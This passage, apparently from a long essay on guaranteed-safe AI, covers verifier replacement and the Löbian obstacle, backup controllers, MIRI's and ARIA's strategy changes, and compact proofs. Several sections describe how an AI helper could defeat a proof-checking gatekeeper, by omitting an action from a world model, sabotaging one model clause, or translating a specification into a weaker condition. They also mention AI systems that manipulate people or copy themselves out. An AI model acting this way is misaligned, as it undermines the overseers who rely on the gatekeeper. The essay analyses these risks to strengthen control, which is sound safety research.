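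This is one step down the series that runs from T₃ to T₀, which is enough as long as the checker never has to approve another checker. A world model with random differential equations needs more than whole-number arithmetic, but set theory can also justify trusting the systems that logicians normally use to study such equations.

Nobody can prove set theory sound without assuming something stronger. Mathematicians accept it because its axioms seem right and a century of use has turned up no contradiction. A gatekeeper's builders would rely on the same judgement, and would have to make it only once. No supporter of guaranteed-safe AI is known to have spelled out this answer to the obstacle, but it uses only standard logic.

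*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the more sweeping argument that no such arrangement can work. It claims that verifying a general AI system runs into classical impossibility theorems. One is Rice's theorem, under which no program can correctly decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program has a given kind of behaviour. Handing verification to a more capable supervisor, and then to another above that one, would, according to the paper, reproduce the impossibility at every level.

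A gatekeeper accepts a controller when it receives a valid proof and otherwise rejects it. It therefore does not need to decide every case, but it will reject some safe controllers. People have to trust only the simplest program in the scheme, so the gatekeeper's safety does not depend on a series of ever more capable supervisors.

That answer assumes that the gatekeeper AI only searches for proofs and a small program checks them, so nobody has to trust the AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes the gatekeeper as "a targeted AI" whose job is to understand fully how an autonomous AI agent's actions affect the world. If the gatekeeper uses its own judgement about consequences to decide what to allow, people need some reason to trust that judgement. They might then ask a more capable AI system to assess it, which would start the regress.

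### When somebody replaces the verifier

The reply to the charge depends on a fixed verifier, but engineers rarely leave software unchanged for decades. If an AI system writes a faster verifier for the grid after five years, the Löbian obstacle may return, depending on what the old verifier has to prove about the new one. The following analysis is a reconstruction.

Suppose first that the new program is meant to accept only statements that already have proofs in the old system T. The old verifier then has to check a proof of this claim:

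if the new verifier accepts φ, then T has a proof of φ

The claim is about how two programs behave, not whether T's theorems are true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. Anyone who trusted the old verifier's logic then has the same reason to trust the new program.

If the engineers want stronger axioms, perhaps because a new world model requires them, they cannot use the old verifier to justify the change. T₀ cannot prove that T₁ is reliable, because that would also prove T₀'s own consistency. People would have to examine the new axioms and decide whether to accept them, as they did with the original ones.

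The gatekeeper faces the full obstacle again, like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent, if it is supposed to approve its own replacements, with the same axioms, on the ground that whatever the new verifier proves will be true. Its designers could start it with T₃ and allow three replacements, each with a weaker logic, or they could let only people replace the verifier. The second option seems workable for a power grid, where a replacement every few years might be enough.

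A replacement can also happen without anyone planning it. The AI system behind the gatekeeper might submit a design for an automatic control centre that has its own proof checker and sends commands without further inspection. To certify that design, the verifier would have to show that everything the inner checker passes is safe. A prudent specification would require the outer gatekeeper to stay in place or allow only a weaker logic in the inner checker.

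*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) covers a related case, in which a system may change itself only if the change passes verification. It lists the Löbian obstacle as one of the difficulties that arise when an agent has to verify a more capable successor or delegate to it. A supporter of guaranteed-safe AI can avoid all of these difficulties by forbidding automatic changes to the gatekeeper, but then people have to take part in every change. If they want AI systems to redesign the gatekeeper every week, they will be tempted to approve the changes unread or to let the gatekeeper approve them.

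### Guarantees that expire

Ammann points out a trade-off in the fixed-term permissions that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for AI systems. A shorter term usually makes the proof easier, but the next proof has to be ready sooner. Whatever the term's length, what happens after it ends depends on a verification that nobody has done yet. The next proof may not be ready in time, or the verifier may accept one that it shouldn't.

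A backup controller deals with a proof that doesn't arrive. Take the tank of liquid that has to stay at or below 50 degrees. An advanced AI controller can heat it by up to 3 degrees per step. The backup does nothing but turn the heater off, after which leftover heat can still add up to 3 degrees before the tank cools. The backup can therefore keep the tank safe from any temperature up to 47. Call the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe R, and let M(s, a) be the set of states that the model allows after command a in state s. The verifier lets the advanced controller's command through only if

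M(s, a) ⊆ R

At 41 degrees, the verifier can allow a step at full heat, which brings the tank to 44 at most. It can also allow a second step, which brings the tank to 47 at most, still within R. From 47, a third step could bring the tank to 50, and leftover heat could then take it to 53, so the verifier blocks that step. The backup turns the heater off, and the temperature peaks at 50 at most. The backup would also turn the heater off if the verifier crashed at 47 degrees.

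The advanced controller may be too complicated for anyone to prove much about its long-term behaviour. Ammann explains that with this arrangement the verifier has to check only a short way ahead, at least two steps. If it predicts that the system would leave R after two more steps, the backup can take over at the next step. The long-term proof concerns only the backup, which engineers can make simple enough to verify once and leave unchanged.

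Dalrymple and colleagues give a self-driving car as another example. Its backup system has a smaller specification than the main system and a world model with weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so it remains reliable in conditions that the main model excludes. There may be several levels of backup. The first might pull the car over, and the second might only brake in its lane.

The backup does not help when the verifier accepts a false proof, because the dangerous command then goes through. This cannot happen if the checker is sound and the model is right. But to guarantee on 1 January that the tank will be safe all year, one must assume that every command the verifier accepts during the year will keep the tank within R. The Löbian obstacle restricts exactly this kind of claim about all the verifier's future proofs.

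The January proof cannot establish the premise in general if it has to use the same logic as the daily checks, but it can if engineers write it in set theory and the daily checks use arithmetic. The question does not come up if nobody asks for a proof about the whole year and people rely on a checker they have examined. Neither Ammann nor the position paper is known to discuss this.

Some researchers who do want AI systems to improve themselves also accept limited guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded horizon. Approximate guarantees wear away with repetition, even without any self-reference. If a system has at most a chance ε of failing in each period, however the earlier ones went, its chance of getting through n periods is at least

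(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in ten thousand and daily renewal, there is up to a 3.6% chance of failure over a year. Engineers who want one in ten thousand for the whole year need a daily figure of less than one in three million. The tank's operators can reach this more easily than most, because the tank's backup only has to turn off a heater.

### The AI systems that help to build the gatekeeper

The Löbian obstacle concerns what a formal system can prove about itself. Solving it would not settle whether people can trust an AI system that helps them write models and proofs, because the AI could sabotage the world model even if the logic is sound. Nor would establishing that trust solve the obstacle, since people might have good reason to trust an AI assistant without a theorem proving that it is trustworthy.

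Using AI to search for proofs requires the least trust, because a correct checker rejects invalid proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues would reduce the remaining danger by training an AI system that only works with a theorem prover and enlarges a library of formal facts. The system would be trained on texts about mathematics and computer science and have no significant knowledge of the world beyond them.

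Translating ordinary language into formulas is more delicate. In the training method they outline, one AI system translates mathematical statements into formal ones and another tries to prove them. The method counts a translation as correct if the prover succeeds and the result is as useful for proving other statements as the original was. This may work well for mathematics, where a wrong translation tends to cause problems elsewhere in the theory. It would be riskier for a safety specification. An AI system might translate "no line ever carries more than its rated load" as a condition on the load at the start of each hour. This weaker condition is easier to prove, and the checker would correctly accept the proof.

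World models require even more trust, because no proof can show that a model matches the world. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post that disputes the importance of Löb's theorem here, illustrates this with a chess-playing agent that has never heard of castling. Its logic may be faultless, but it will draw false conclusions about any game in which castling is possible. Similarly, an AI system could defeat a gatekeeper without attacking its logic, by leaving a possible action out of the model of the grid and later submitting a plan that used it.

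Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of a world model as readable programs, and they expect the main challenge to be predictive accuracy. Ammann worries more about who writes the model. She doesn't want people to automate the modelling fully, because that would expose them to the AI system's mistakes and to deliberate scheming. She would train narrow AI systems only to assist the human experts who write and audit the model. ARIA's 2024 thesis proposed a larger role for frontier AI, which would collaborate with people to build the gatekeeper. A more general assistant would know more about the world it is modelling and could hide an omission better.

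An audit would have to be nearly complete. If a model has 10,000 clauses, one of them is sabotaged and reviewers study a random 500, they have a 95% chance of missing it. An omission is harder to find, because there is no clause to study. Comparing the model with measurements catches errors that affect ordinary operation, but a saboteur would choose an error that matters only in very rare conditions.

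Demski and colleagues would see this as another part of their subject. They list human trust in AI systems among the uses of a theory of tiling, and ask whether people would have reason to wish an AI system had decided differently. But they also say that tiling theorems are a long way from offering significant practical advice, so anyone building a gatekeeper in the next few years will have to do it without them.

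One possible precaution against sabotage uses a set of models, although nobody is known to have proposed it for that purpose. Two AI systems from different developers could each model the same grid with the same variables, and the verifier could require every command to be safe under both models. In the notation used for sound models, it would check the union M₁(s) ∪ M₂(s), which contains everything that can really happen if either model does. A saboteur would then have to corrupt both models. However, the verifier would refuse more commands than it would with one model, and the precaution would fail if the two systems had learned the same mistake from the same textbooks or were able to cooperate.

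## MIRI's pessimism after 2024 and the question of time

Most precautions around a gatekeeper take time, such as writing two independent models of a power grid instead of one. By 2023 MIRI's leaders had concluded that technical research on AI safety would probably not produce answers soon enough. They began to put most of their effort into persuading governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and in 2024 they parted with their own agent-foundations team. If they are right about the timing, guaranteed-safe AI could come too late even if it is sound in principle.

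### What MIRI changed

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained its new priorities in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its views to a broad audience, and continue some research, probably as a lower priority. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had lost hope that a technical solution would arrive in time, while policymakers and the public had reacted to warnings of extinction more reasonably than it had expected. He still thought policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but preferred them because every other plan MIRI knew of looked even less likely to succeed.

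One colleague disagreed in a footnote. This person thought MIRI had more to offer in the medium to long term through research than through campaigning, and could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards.

The agent-foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024 to continue as independent researchers. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship. Abram Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar" and gave the time such research takes, not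 the quality of the results, as its reason.

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024), Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, wrote that the new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Some of that research continued, but a member of the communications team, replying to a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, said there was much less of it than before.

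Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They predict that artificial superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Late that year, MIRI's governance researchers published a proposal for the international agreement they wanted.

### General pessimism and guaranteed-safe AI

None of these decisions was a judgement on guaranteed-safe AI. Bourgon published his update before the position paper named the approach, and he did not discuss the earlier proposals by Dalrymple or by Tegmark and Omohundro. He wrote that most of the alignment field was working on topics other than the core difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away, but he did not say whether he meant to include projects like these. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about agent foundations, so their change of strategy is not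 evidence for one programme over the other.

Soares and Yudkowsky's more specific remarks do not amount to a judgement of guaranteed-safe AI either. Soares called Dalrymple's plan "maybe feasible", but that depended on technical hopes he doubted. When he and Yudkowsky answered "No" to the question of whether they were demanding provably safe AI, they were explaining what standard of safety they would accept, not whether they would welcome a working gatekeeper if somebody built one.

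According to Bourgon, the two men also believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would first enhance human cognition, for instance by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave the problem to the resulting smarter people. On this view, even twenty more years might not be enough for today's researchers. It is unclear whether they would apply the same view to a scheme that tries to contain an AI system without aligning it.

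### The argument from time

Let t be the number of years until a safety method is ready, and d the number of years until AI systems arrive that need it. Let h be the length of any halt that governments impose before then. The method is ready in time if

t ≤ d + h

MIRI's leaders think that safety methods will take a long time to develop and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive soon, so they are trying to gain time through a halt in AI development. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was 9 years away and the mean was 14.6. If AGI is 9 years away and a safety method takes 15 years to develop, the halt would have to last at least six years for the method to be ready in time.

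A halt therefore makes slow research more valuable. Bourgon's pessimism was conditional, since he doubted that technical work would produce results if policy failed to give the field more time. He also expected regulators to have trouble telling when it was safe to end the halt. Guaranteed-safe AI might help them, because officials can check a proof against a published specification more easily than they can judge an AI company's assurances, but they would still have to decide whether to trust the world model.

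Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI mostly don't dispute that time is short. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had forecast human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI in 2028 or 2029. Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro started from that forecast when they discussed the prospects of guaranteed-safe AI in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* in July 2024. Ammann wrote in her 2026 programme thesis that other people would build the most consequential applications of ARIA's programme after it ends.

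Their main answer is that AI will shorten t, the time needed to build the necessary models. Suppose that this would take 40 years with the tools of 2024, and that dangerous systems arrive after 8 years. If AI makes the work ten times faster from year 5, the remaining 35 years of work take 3.5 years, and the models are ready after 8.5 years, half a year too late. If the help comes in year 4, they are ready after 7.6 years. The outcome depends heavily on when AI becomes useful for modelling compared with when it becomes dangerous.

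A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought most of the plan wouldn't work without AI systems so good that the plan would be irrelevant. Ammann argues in the post that the necessary skills are close to existing ones. Programming assistants were already useful, and a system called WorldCoder had shown early signs that AI could help write world models. The narrow assistants she wants to train might give people the help they need without having the most dangerous abilities. This is plausible for checking a formula or suggesting a missing equation, but less so for anticipating every way a grid can fail, which takes broad knowledge.

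Even if the research is likely to be late, stopping development should come first only if a halt is achievable, or at least more likely to succeed than the research. Bourgon made this comparison without giving figures, and both chances were small. A commenter on his update expected instead that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical work. The two efforts also don't compete for all the same people, since a specialist in proof software who stops working on verification won't necessarily be good at diplomacy.

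### The AI systems Ammann wants to contain

Ammann also argues that guaranteed-safe AI doesn't have to be ready for every future system, because it is meant for a limited range of capability. The range starts with systems that could significantly help a malicious group cause large-scale harm. More capable systems within the range might manipulate the people they talk to, copy themselves to outside computers or improve themselves through their own research. The range ends at the point where a system could discover and exploit new physics by computation alone.

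Ammann describes the approach as "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI". ASL-4 is a high-risk level in Anthropic's safety policy. As she understood it in early 2025, the leading AI companies had no concrete plan for such systems. They expected to have a better idea by the time the systems arrived, and some had promised to pause if they didn't. She compares guaranteed-safe AI with that situation, not with a finished solution to alignment. She wants an "anytime" portfolio, which would always give people the best available protection for current AI systems.

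This is a good reply to the objection that the approach cannot contain a superintelligence. Time is still a problem, because AI systems may pass through the range quickly. If the most capable systems stay within it for five years and gatekeepers are ready after two, people can use the gatekeepers on those systems for three years. If the systems pass through in eighteen months, the gatekeepers are ready too late to contain the most capable ones, though they could still be useful for weaker systems.

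Ammann hopes that a few years of protection would have lasting effects. People could use contained AI systems to secure power grids and software, which would make later attacks by AI systems or people less damaging. MIRI's leaders might answer that a superintelligence would get past defences built against weaker systems. But a halt would fit well with Ammann's plan if it came while AI systems were still within the range her plan covers, since it would keep them there. The two strategies conflict mainly if they compete for money or people, or if governments treat the prospect of gatekeepers as a reason not to halt.

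### Proofs and treaties

Governments and companies that don't trust one another would have to agree to a halt, and Ammann thinks proofs could help them check one another's compliance. She suggests using *zero-knowledge proofs*, cryptographic methods for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could show that its computers had stayed within a limit on training without disclosing its model or its data. Rivals would find tests and expert evaluations harder to trust unless the company shared far more.

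Omohundro made a related suggestion in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*. He said that fairly simple hardware with proven properties could impose joint constraints on several parties, so that none could break an agreement while the others kept it. He and Tegmark call such arrangements "provable contracts".

MIRI's governance researchers also put verification at the centre of their proposed treaty, but they mean checking that countries comply with it. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. It would enforce the limit by tracking AI chips and verifying what people use them for. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025), which reproduced the proposal's abstract, compared this kind of verification to checking that a country has no enriched uranium.

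Suppose such a treaty allows at most 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in one training run. A company declares a site with a thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, so a run would reach the limit after a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The company could use secure records to prove that no run at the site had lasted longer.

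That proof would not reveal a second site that the company never declared. Inspectors would have to find it by tracking the chips, as MIRI proposes. The company might also train a model for eleven days, move it half-finished to another declared site and continue there. Each site would have a valid proof that it had kept to the limit. To prevent this, the negotiators would have to define a training run to include all training of the same model, at any site, which is a small case of the specification problem.

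Ammann's method is even less suited to checking the ban on research. MIRI wants to stop work that advances towards superintelligence, and nobody could verify from a computer's records that a group of scientists had not discussed such work. For this ban, MIRI relies on legal prohibitions and several kinds of monitoring. Proofs could make inspections at declared sites less intrusive, and so perhaps easier for a government to accept, but they would replace only part of MIRI's proposed system.

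Both approaches also need political support. MIRI's researchers think their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI responded by campaigning for it. Ammann had become less hopeful about consensus on gatekeepers, so she turned her programme towards making society more resilient, which is useful even without an agreement.

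### "Vaporware" and a bet about a lock

Hatfield-Dodds, the critic from Anthropic, had a simpler complaint about time. "It's vaporware," he wrote below Ammann's post in early 2025, using the software industry's term for products that are announced but never delivered. He had attended the workshop where the position paper was drafted and had turned down an offer to co-author it. Detailed papers did not persuade him, and he asked for a demonstration.

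Another commenter thought the charge was unfair. The position paper was less than a year old, and Tegmark and Omohundro's paper was about a year and a half old. ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests. This commenter knew of no researcher in the area who had promised a significant project for 2024. Several had chosen to do conceptual work first and wait for AI to get better at writing proofs.

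That was a reasonable defence in early 2025, but each year without a demonstration weakens it. Hatfield-Dodds had already agreed to a test with a date in 2024, when he bet one of the position paper's co-authors $10,000 against $1,000 about a mechanical lock, one of the projects that supporters had suggested.

Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a formally verified design for a lock that rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one, perhaps in an open challenge at the hacking conference DEF CON. Hatfield-Dodds also wins if they succeed, and the co-author wins if credible attempts fail. The experts may study the design beforehand, which must allow for at least a thousand different keys. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone manufactured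 the locks, each side gives half of its stake to charity.

In October 2026 the first deadline was still almost three months away. Leaving aside the charity outcome, Hatfield-Dodds breaks even if his chance of winning is 10 in 11, or about 91%, so he was presumably very confident. The co-author needed only a little more than a 9% chance of winning to make the bet worthwhile, and so could have accepted it without expecting such a lock to appear.

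The negotiations also ran into the specification problem, even though a lock has few moving parts and one purpose. One participant asked whether a custom-built device that defeated the lock in a surprising way would count as "picking" it. A robot arm that took the master key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket presumably would not count. Another participant replied that much of the proof's difficulty lay in finding a good definition, and suggested leaving the question to a trusted human arbiter.

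### ARIA changes course

ARIA's own programme was the largest test of whether guaranteed-safe AI could deliver in time. On 28 November 2025, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why he was changing the programme. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected at the time. Measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded his expectations.

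ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine-learning side of the gatekeeper. When applications were about to close, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no one. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and ARIA cancelled the funding. In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications.

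| Part of the programme | Earlier plan | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | £18 million to develop AI that can use the modelling tools | Cancelled, with the money moved to the tools |
| Tools for modelling and proof | Mainly for controlling physical systems | Also for software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal knowledge |
| Applications | Further work on physical systems such as energy networks | Mainly cybersecurity, while existing projects finish |

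Faster progress in AI thus made one expensive part of the plan unnecessary, as Ammann's reply about AI assistance would suggest, but it also undermined the plan's original purpose. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much safer than a general-purpose chatbot. It said this purpose depended on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events had proved this hypothesis false. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI systems behind it, so proving that gatekeepers work does not contain dangerous systems that anyone can get without one.

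Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann soon afterwards. On 30 April 2026 ARIA (2026) described the handover as recent and said that Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years. Ammann had helped run it since before its launch. ARIA presented the move as Dalrymple's own decision and did not link it to the change of course.

By late 2026 the programme had produced more theory and preparation than working safeguards. ARIA was funding 22 theory projects meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. In April 2026 two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining proofs that a system's parts are stable into a proof about the whole. This method would be useful for a grid, which is too large to analyse in one piece. Another team had interviewed more than 80 people working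 in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains and was developing products with industrial partners.

The cybersecurity work had only just begun. ARIA had chosen eight projects to share £22 million, with targets ranging from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA said teams would work in eight-week sprints so they could keep adjusting their goals to what AI could do. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI – Cybersecurity*, teams could still apply until 31 October 2026 for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each.

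These results don't support the label "vaporware" in its strict sense, since researchers have published theory and built models. But Hatfield-Dodds had asked for a finished demonstration, and ARIA still described its main ones as future work. The programme's planned length made an early answer unlikely. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the tooling projects alone were to last 27 to 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 on whether to continue.

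Commenters on Ammann's post had disagreed over whether better software security counts as AI safety. One thought it worthwhile but "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that the leading AI companies were nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A single theft could end a lead in AI that a company or government hoped to use to slow everyone down. Verified software would therefore be useful to people who want to halt AI development as well as to those who want to continue it.

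### If proofs became free

Supporters are counting on AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and there is good evidence of progress. In early 2025 Ammann reported that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formalised mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. That November, Tegmark reported in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that AI's success rate at verifying programs in the language Dafny had risen from 68% to 96%, also in a year. He was also working on what he called "vericoding", in which an AI system receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

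Those vericoding figures come from a set of tasks with 12,504 specifications, according to the newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*. The same issue describes a harder test, VerifyThisBench, in which AI systems get a problem in ordinary language and must write the formal specification themselves before producing the program and the proof. Even leading models passed less than 4% of the time. The two tests used different problems and models, so the missing specifications may not explain the whole gap. AI systems have also improved since, so these percentages are a poor guide to what they can do today.

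Suppose AI systems could instantly find any proof that exists. The time saved would depend on how much of the work is proving. If a gatekeeper takes ten years to build, instant proofs would cut the total to four years if proving takes six of the ten, but only to eight if it takes two. The rest of the time is spent writing the model, gathering measurements and agreeing on the specification.

Software benefits most, because much of what a proof has to describe is something people designed and wrote down. The American defence research agency DARPA showed a decade ago that verified software could withstand determined attackers, including on a helicopter with people on board. The work took a great deal of labour, and the amount grew steeply with the size of the system. Proofs that took little labour would remove much of that obstacle, which helps to explain why ARIA turned to cybersecurity first.

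Effortless proofs would help less directly with world models. Engineers could check a grid controller again after every new measurement, so they could correct a bad model as soon as they noticed a problem. They could also test the model by deriving its consequences. For example, a model is wrong if it implies that a power line can carry a negative load. But a prover can only derive what follows from the model, so it could not have shown a chemist in 1880 that their model was missing radioactivity.

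Specifications would benefit in a similar way. Engineers could ask whether the rules for a grid controller allow the temperature in a flat to fall to 5 degrees in January, and be certain of the answer within seconds. That would speed up the search Ammann suggests for surprising consequences. The model would need to include indoor temperatures, and somebody would still have to say which results were unacceptable.

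Making proofs easier to produce might make bad specifications more dangerous. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on tasks from ARIA's tools, because an AI system cannot satisfy a proof checker by handling only the cases a tester chose. But it can still satisfy a badly written specification in a way nobody intended. When proofs take a lot of work, engineers verify a few important systems and may study each specification for months. If AI systems produce hundreds of verified controllers a week, people will have to approve specifications at the same rate or let AI systems approve them.

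The newsletter's author thinks somebody should fund an organisation to get specifications from people and check that they mean what those people want. ARIA already funds some of this work. In her thesis, Ammann predicts that as proof becomes automatic, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and she is funding tools to help a small team of people audit the work of many AI agents. The tools can highlight the important choices, but the tenants, engineers and officials who have to live with those choices still need time to think about them.

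## The case that guaranteed-safe AI continues agent foundations

ARIA's tools for auditing models are based on mathematical theory that the agency has paid Vanessa Kosoy, among others, to develop. This is one reason to see guaranteed-safe AI as a practical application of agent foundations. But one programme can continue another by using the same methods, pursuing the same aim or employing the same people, and any of these can be true without the others. No one is known to have made the full case for continuity, so each kind of continuity needs its own evidence.

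### A language for world models

Dalrymple's programme began with theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) invited researchers to find mathematical ways of representing world models, specifications, neural networks and proofs. Each representation needs a *formal semantics*, an exact definition of what every expression means, so that a program can check proofs about it.

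In his thesis, Dalrymple argued against building a list of the kinds of thing in the world into this language, because the world is too complicated for any such list. He wanted a framework in which people could write many such lists. One of his examples is differential equations, which can describe a planet's orbit or a battery's charge without anyone having to decide beforehand which. The language also has to connect models by different experts, since a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in a power grid model.

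Sam Staton's project at Oxford, *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, shows what this theory involves. It has nine researchers and, according to the University of Oxford, £682,000 from ARIA. ARIA describes three strands of work: bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour, systems that change randomly over time, and a kind of version control for models.

Category theory is the mathematics of how things fit together. In its treatment of probability, the basic building block is a process that turns each input into a probability distribution over outputs. One process might take the weather x and give probabilities for the wind power y, while another takes the wind power and gives probabilities for a shortage z. To join them, one adds up the routes from x to z:

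P(z | x) = sum over all y of P(z | y) × P(y | x)

The result is another process of the same kind, so engineers can build a model of a whole grid from smaller models. Building one is harder when some unknowns have no agreed probability. Suppose nobody can say how likely a cold winter is. In a cold winter, the gas supply has a 4% chance of failing and the wind farms have a 1% chance of falling short. In a mild winter, these chances are reversed. The chance that the gas supply fails, the wind farms fall short, or both is therefore at most 5% in either winter.

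If the modelling language reduces each part of the grid to its worst-case figure before combining them, it adds 4% to 4% and gives a bound of 8%. That bound is valid, but it assumes that the gas supply faces a cold winter while the wind farms face a mild one. If the specification allows 6%, the verifier will reject a grid that meets it. A good modelling language has to represent the fact that both parts face the same winter.

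Researchers in agent foundations work with similar mathematics. Infra-Bayesianism also uses sets of probability distributions, and Dalrymple wanted a single framework for uncertainty with and without probabilities. But *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* mentions infra-Bayesian probabilities only in brackets, as an alternative to the older theory of imprecise probability, and an engineer could use Staton's results without knowing Kosoy's work.

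Another ARIA project addresses a question close to one that John Wentworth studies. Fernando Rosas, at the University of Sussex, is looking for the variables and the level of detail that let a model simulate a system accurately with little computation. Wentworth wants to know which of these simplifications very different minds would all arrive at. In a power grid, for example, a single frequency can often represent the state of thousands of machines. Rosas would want to know when that simplification stops being accurate, while Wentworth would want to know whether a very different mind would also choose it.

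This theory mostly lacks a definition of an agent. Dalrymple wrote that neural networks pose no problem for the meaning of his language because they are "just continuous functions", rules that turn inputs into outputs without sudden jumps. A verifier needs nothing more, but the description fits a harmless controller and a treacherous one equally well, and much of agent foundations aims to tell them apart. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore does continue the methods of agent foundations, but only narrowly, mainly in the mathematics of uncertainty, which neither programme invented.

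### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Jason Gross's work on *compact proofs* is closer to agent foundations in one respect, because it deals with what happens inside a neural network. It builds on *mechanistic interpretability*, in which researchers try to work out from a trained network's weights (its internal numbers) what procedure it follows. Their explanations can sound convincing but be wrong or incomplete. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations by turning them into proofs.

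On this view, understanding shortens a proof. For example, you could prove that any two odd numbers below a million have an even sum by checking all 250 billion pairs, but if you know that every odd number is one more than an even number, the proof takes only a line or two.

Gross and his colleagues trained 151 very small transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%. The networks put more attention on larger numbers and then copy the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention on it by about 3.4. Given 7, 12, 40 and 41, a network puts roughly 77% of its attention on 41 and nearly all the rest on 40.

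Each proof combines a program C, which takes a network's weights and calculates a figure, with a general argument that the figure is never too high:

C(M) ≤ the true accuracy of M, for every network M of this design

The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation C needs. If the researchers have misunderstood a network, C returns a disappointingly low figure, but not a false one. They devised 102 such strategies, of which these are typical:

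| Proof | What it uses about the network | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Its division into separate parts, and the small effect of the numbers' order | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also the way attention grows with a number's size | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | The same | About 2 million | 34.9% |

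The cubic proof needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If a network gets all the relevant inputs of this kind right, it also gets the corresponding input with more different numbers right. This small amount of understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

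The refinement in the sub-cubic proof mostly corrects the same mistake as in the two-winters example. Without it, the calculation finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately, so the same input number can have two different values at once. The refinement doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

To show understanding, a proof must be short and give a strong guarantee, since it is trivial to prove that accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the guarantee gets stronger as the explanation gets more accurate. Several of their proofs treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number, which is nearly true. The more nearly true this was of a network, the higher the guarantee tended to be, although even in the clearest case this explained only 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

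The main difficulty was noise, the many small errors in a network that mostly cancel out. A proof has to allow for all of them adding up unless somebody can show why they don't. When the team simplified each step of the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Omohundro gave a simple example of the same problem in a discussion of formal verification. If x lies between 0 and 1, the simplest method for bounding x − x gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

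### What compact proofs can do for safety

In *Compact Proofs*, an October 2024 Topos Institute talk, Gross's team presented proof length as a target for automated research. An AI system that explains networks could produce plausible nonsense, but a short proof with a strong guarantee would be hard to fake. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to assess mechanistic explanations, however researchers arrived at them, and cites two follow-up papers, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025).

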